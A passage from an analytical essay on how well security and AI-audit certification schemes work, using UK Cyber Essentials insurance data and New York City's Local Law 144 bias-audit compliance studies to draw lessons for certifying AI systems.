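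Comparing organisations with the same insurance cover is fairer, but it doesn't remove self-selection. The Record reported that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible British organisations, or about 0.6%, held a certificate in early 2024. Organisations that volunteer for a security scheme are probably more careful than average. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation* found that 23% of the scheme's users had also taken up the much broader ISO 27001, which may explain some of the difference in claims.

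Some invented figures show how large this effect could be. Suppose careful firms make 1 claim per 1,000 firms each year and careless firms make 20. If all certified firms are careful, they make 1 claim per 1,000. If 40% of the uncertified firms are careful, that group makes

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 20 = 12.4 claims per 1,000.

Certified firms would then make 92% fewer claims even if the certificate changed nothing. But this requires careful firms to be 20 times safer than careless ones. If they were only five times safer, self-selection could explain at most an 80% difference, and only if every uncertified firm were careless. The controls therefore probably prevent some attacks, although the number can't be determined from the insurance figures.

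Claims are also an imperfect count of attacks. A company may never notice a theft, or may decide the loss is too small to report. CyberSmart notes that many certifiers include insurance with the certificate, often for free. A company that never chose its policy might forget it has one, which would reduce claims without making anyone safer.

The impact evaluation included a survey of 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. The survey provides a comparison group for habits and opinions, but it has the same self-selection problem, and respondents can report only the attacks they know about. The speech also cited the confidence of 82% of certified organisations, which is even weaker evidence.

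St James's Place, a wealth management company, requires Cyber Essentials Plus throughout its network of partner firms. It reports about 80% fewer security incidents in IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*. This partly answers the objection about self-selection, because the partner firms have to join. However, the company made the estimate itself, IASME runs the scheme for the government, and other security improvements could have contributed.

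Allocating funding for certification by lottery would give a clearer answer. IASME says one programme paid for 311 small organisations to get Cyber Essentials Plus. If such a programme gets more applicants than it can fund, the government could choose among them at random and, a year later, compare incidents at the funded and unfunded organisations.

### Why the controls could stay the same

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the basic set of controls in Cyber Essentials hasn't changed since 2014, because even sophisticated attackers still exploit basic weaknesses. The scheme had its first major update in 2016, in response to new threats and feedback from early users. It is unclear how much this and later revisions have cost the organisations that had to change their systems.

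Patch management explains some of this stability. The requirement to install patches can keep the same wording for years while vendors release new patches every week. It doesn't have to list the latest flaws, and an assessor can still determine exactly whether each laptop complies.

### An exact measure with a loose scope rule

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

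The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.35 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer can publish the 0.7 and keep using the tool.

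The formula is exact, so two auditors with the same data should calculate the same ratio. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors may therefore use different data and get different ratios.

The scope rule is even looser. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. The city defines this as an employer relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

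Suppose two employers use the same résumé screener. One weights the score at 40%, the interview at 30% and experience at 30%, so the law applies. The other weights the score and the interview at 40% each and experience at 20%, so the law doesn't apply. An outsider can't see these weights, and a manager may not follow them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* observes that the city essentially lets companies decide whether the law covers them.

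### 391 employers, 18 audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, looking for the required documents as a job seeker would. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The employers came mainly from a list of those that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to other kinds of work.

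Wright and colleagues checked what the students had found and asked employers for corrections. They then counted 18 employers with a published audit (5%) and 13 with a notice to candidates (3%). Eleven had both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have used one in a way the law doesn't cover. Others may have sent notices by email, or ignored the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning an outsider can't tell a violation from a legitimate absence. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

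A later search had similar results. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit report they could find by early November 2024. The 44 reports included audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies.

Employers also have a reason to stay outside the law's scope or hide a bad result, since a rejected applicant could use a low ratio in a lawsuit. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The published audits are therefore probably a favourable selection, much like the certified companies in the insurance figures.

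A broader scope rule could remove some of the doubt. According to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), draft rules in Illinois would require a notice whenever an employer uses AI to influence or facilitate a hiring decision. Both employers in the résumé example would have to give notice, whatever weight they claimed to give the score. The draft would cover many more tools than New York's law, but compliance would cost less per tool because it requires notices and records instead of bias audits.

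### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published a report in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential issues, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

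Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the issues concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. Their employer sells bias audits, so it benefits from stricter enforcement.

The Comptroller counted issues, and one company can have several, so the reviewers may have disagreed about fewer than 16 of the 32 companies. If each company had at most one issue of each of the four types, the 17 issues could have come from as few as five companies or as many as 17. The table compares these two extremes and assumes that the city's one case was among those the Comptroller found.

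| | 17 companies with issues | 5 companies with issues |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the same verdict from both reviews | 16 of 32 (50%) | 28 of 32 (88%) |
| Agreement expected by chance | 47% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Cohen's kappa is a common measure of how far two assessors agree beyond chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level of agreement that chance alone would produce. In the right-hand column, the reviewers agree on 88% of companies, mostly because both reviews pass most companies. A certification scheme that reports a high rate of agreement should therefore also report how many companies failed.

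The Comptroller's findings were only potential violations. The city declined to investigate all of them fully and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff were looking for weaknesses in the city's work, which may have made them stricter than an ordinary assessor. So the comparison shows that the two reviews differed a lot, but not which one was right about each company.

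Loose wording explains only part of the gap. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller found that the city's reviewers used neither its formal enforcement workbook nor the technical help available from another department when deciding on potential violations. An assessment procedure can't make verdicts consistent unless assessors follow it. The city has since agreed to improve its reviews and, where appropriate, to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools.

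These 32 companies came from published lists of employers that had posted audits, so even a perfect review of them would have missed the larger problem of employers wrongly deciding that the law didn't apply to them.

The city now has more capacity to look for those employers. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the department announced a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. It is too early to tell whether its reviewers will agree more often with outside auditors.

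### What carries over to AI security

The clearest lesson is that scope rules, like OWASP's assurance levels, should depend on facts that an auditor can observe. If a control applies only to agents that "substantially" affect a business process, companies will have the same freedom as New York's employers. A drafter can also make exclusions visible:

*The organisation lists every AI system it uses. For each system that it treats as outside this control, it records the fact that puts the system outside.*

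An auditor can compare the list with software bills to find missing systems, and then test some of the exclusions. If the company has excluded a chatbot because it can't use tools, the auditor can check its permissions and ask the chatbot to send a message. Researchers could also use the list to find out how many systems a scheme covers, which Wright and colleagues couldn't determine.

Hands-on tests should also carry over to AI security controls, though these two schemes provide only modest evidence for this. The insurance figures don't separate the basic certificate from Cyber Essentials Plus, which adds hands-on tests. The open internet connection at Anthropic's testing partner is a stronger argument for testing.

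A certification scheme could also copy the Comptroller's method by having a second assessor repeat some audits without seeing the first verdict. If assessors disagree on 10% of verdicts, repeating 30 audits gives a 96% chance of finding at least one disagreement.

The success of patch management is harder to reproduce. A public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, most of which a vendor could fix, allowed Such and colleagues to draw a random sample. The same approach works for the operating systems and libraries around a model. Prompt injection has no equivalent patch, so the percentage of known injections that a control stops would be a poor guide to how well it stops new ones.

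The office computers in the study also changed slowly enough for one set of controls to last for years. Agents change much more often, so a company has to keep updating their permissions and tests even if the controls' wording stays the same.

Neither scheme's results show how often two security auditors agree about an AI system, or whether certified AI systems have fewer incidents. Measuring the effect on incidents would take a large study. Suppose 4% of uncertified agents have a serious incident each year and certification halves that to 2%. Researchers would need to follow about 1,140 agents in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need to assign certification at random or otherwise account for self-selection.
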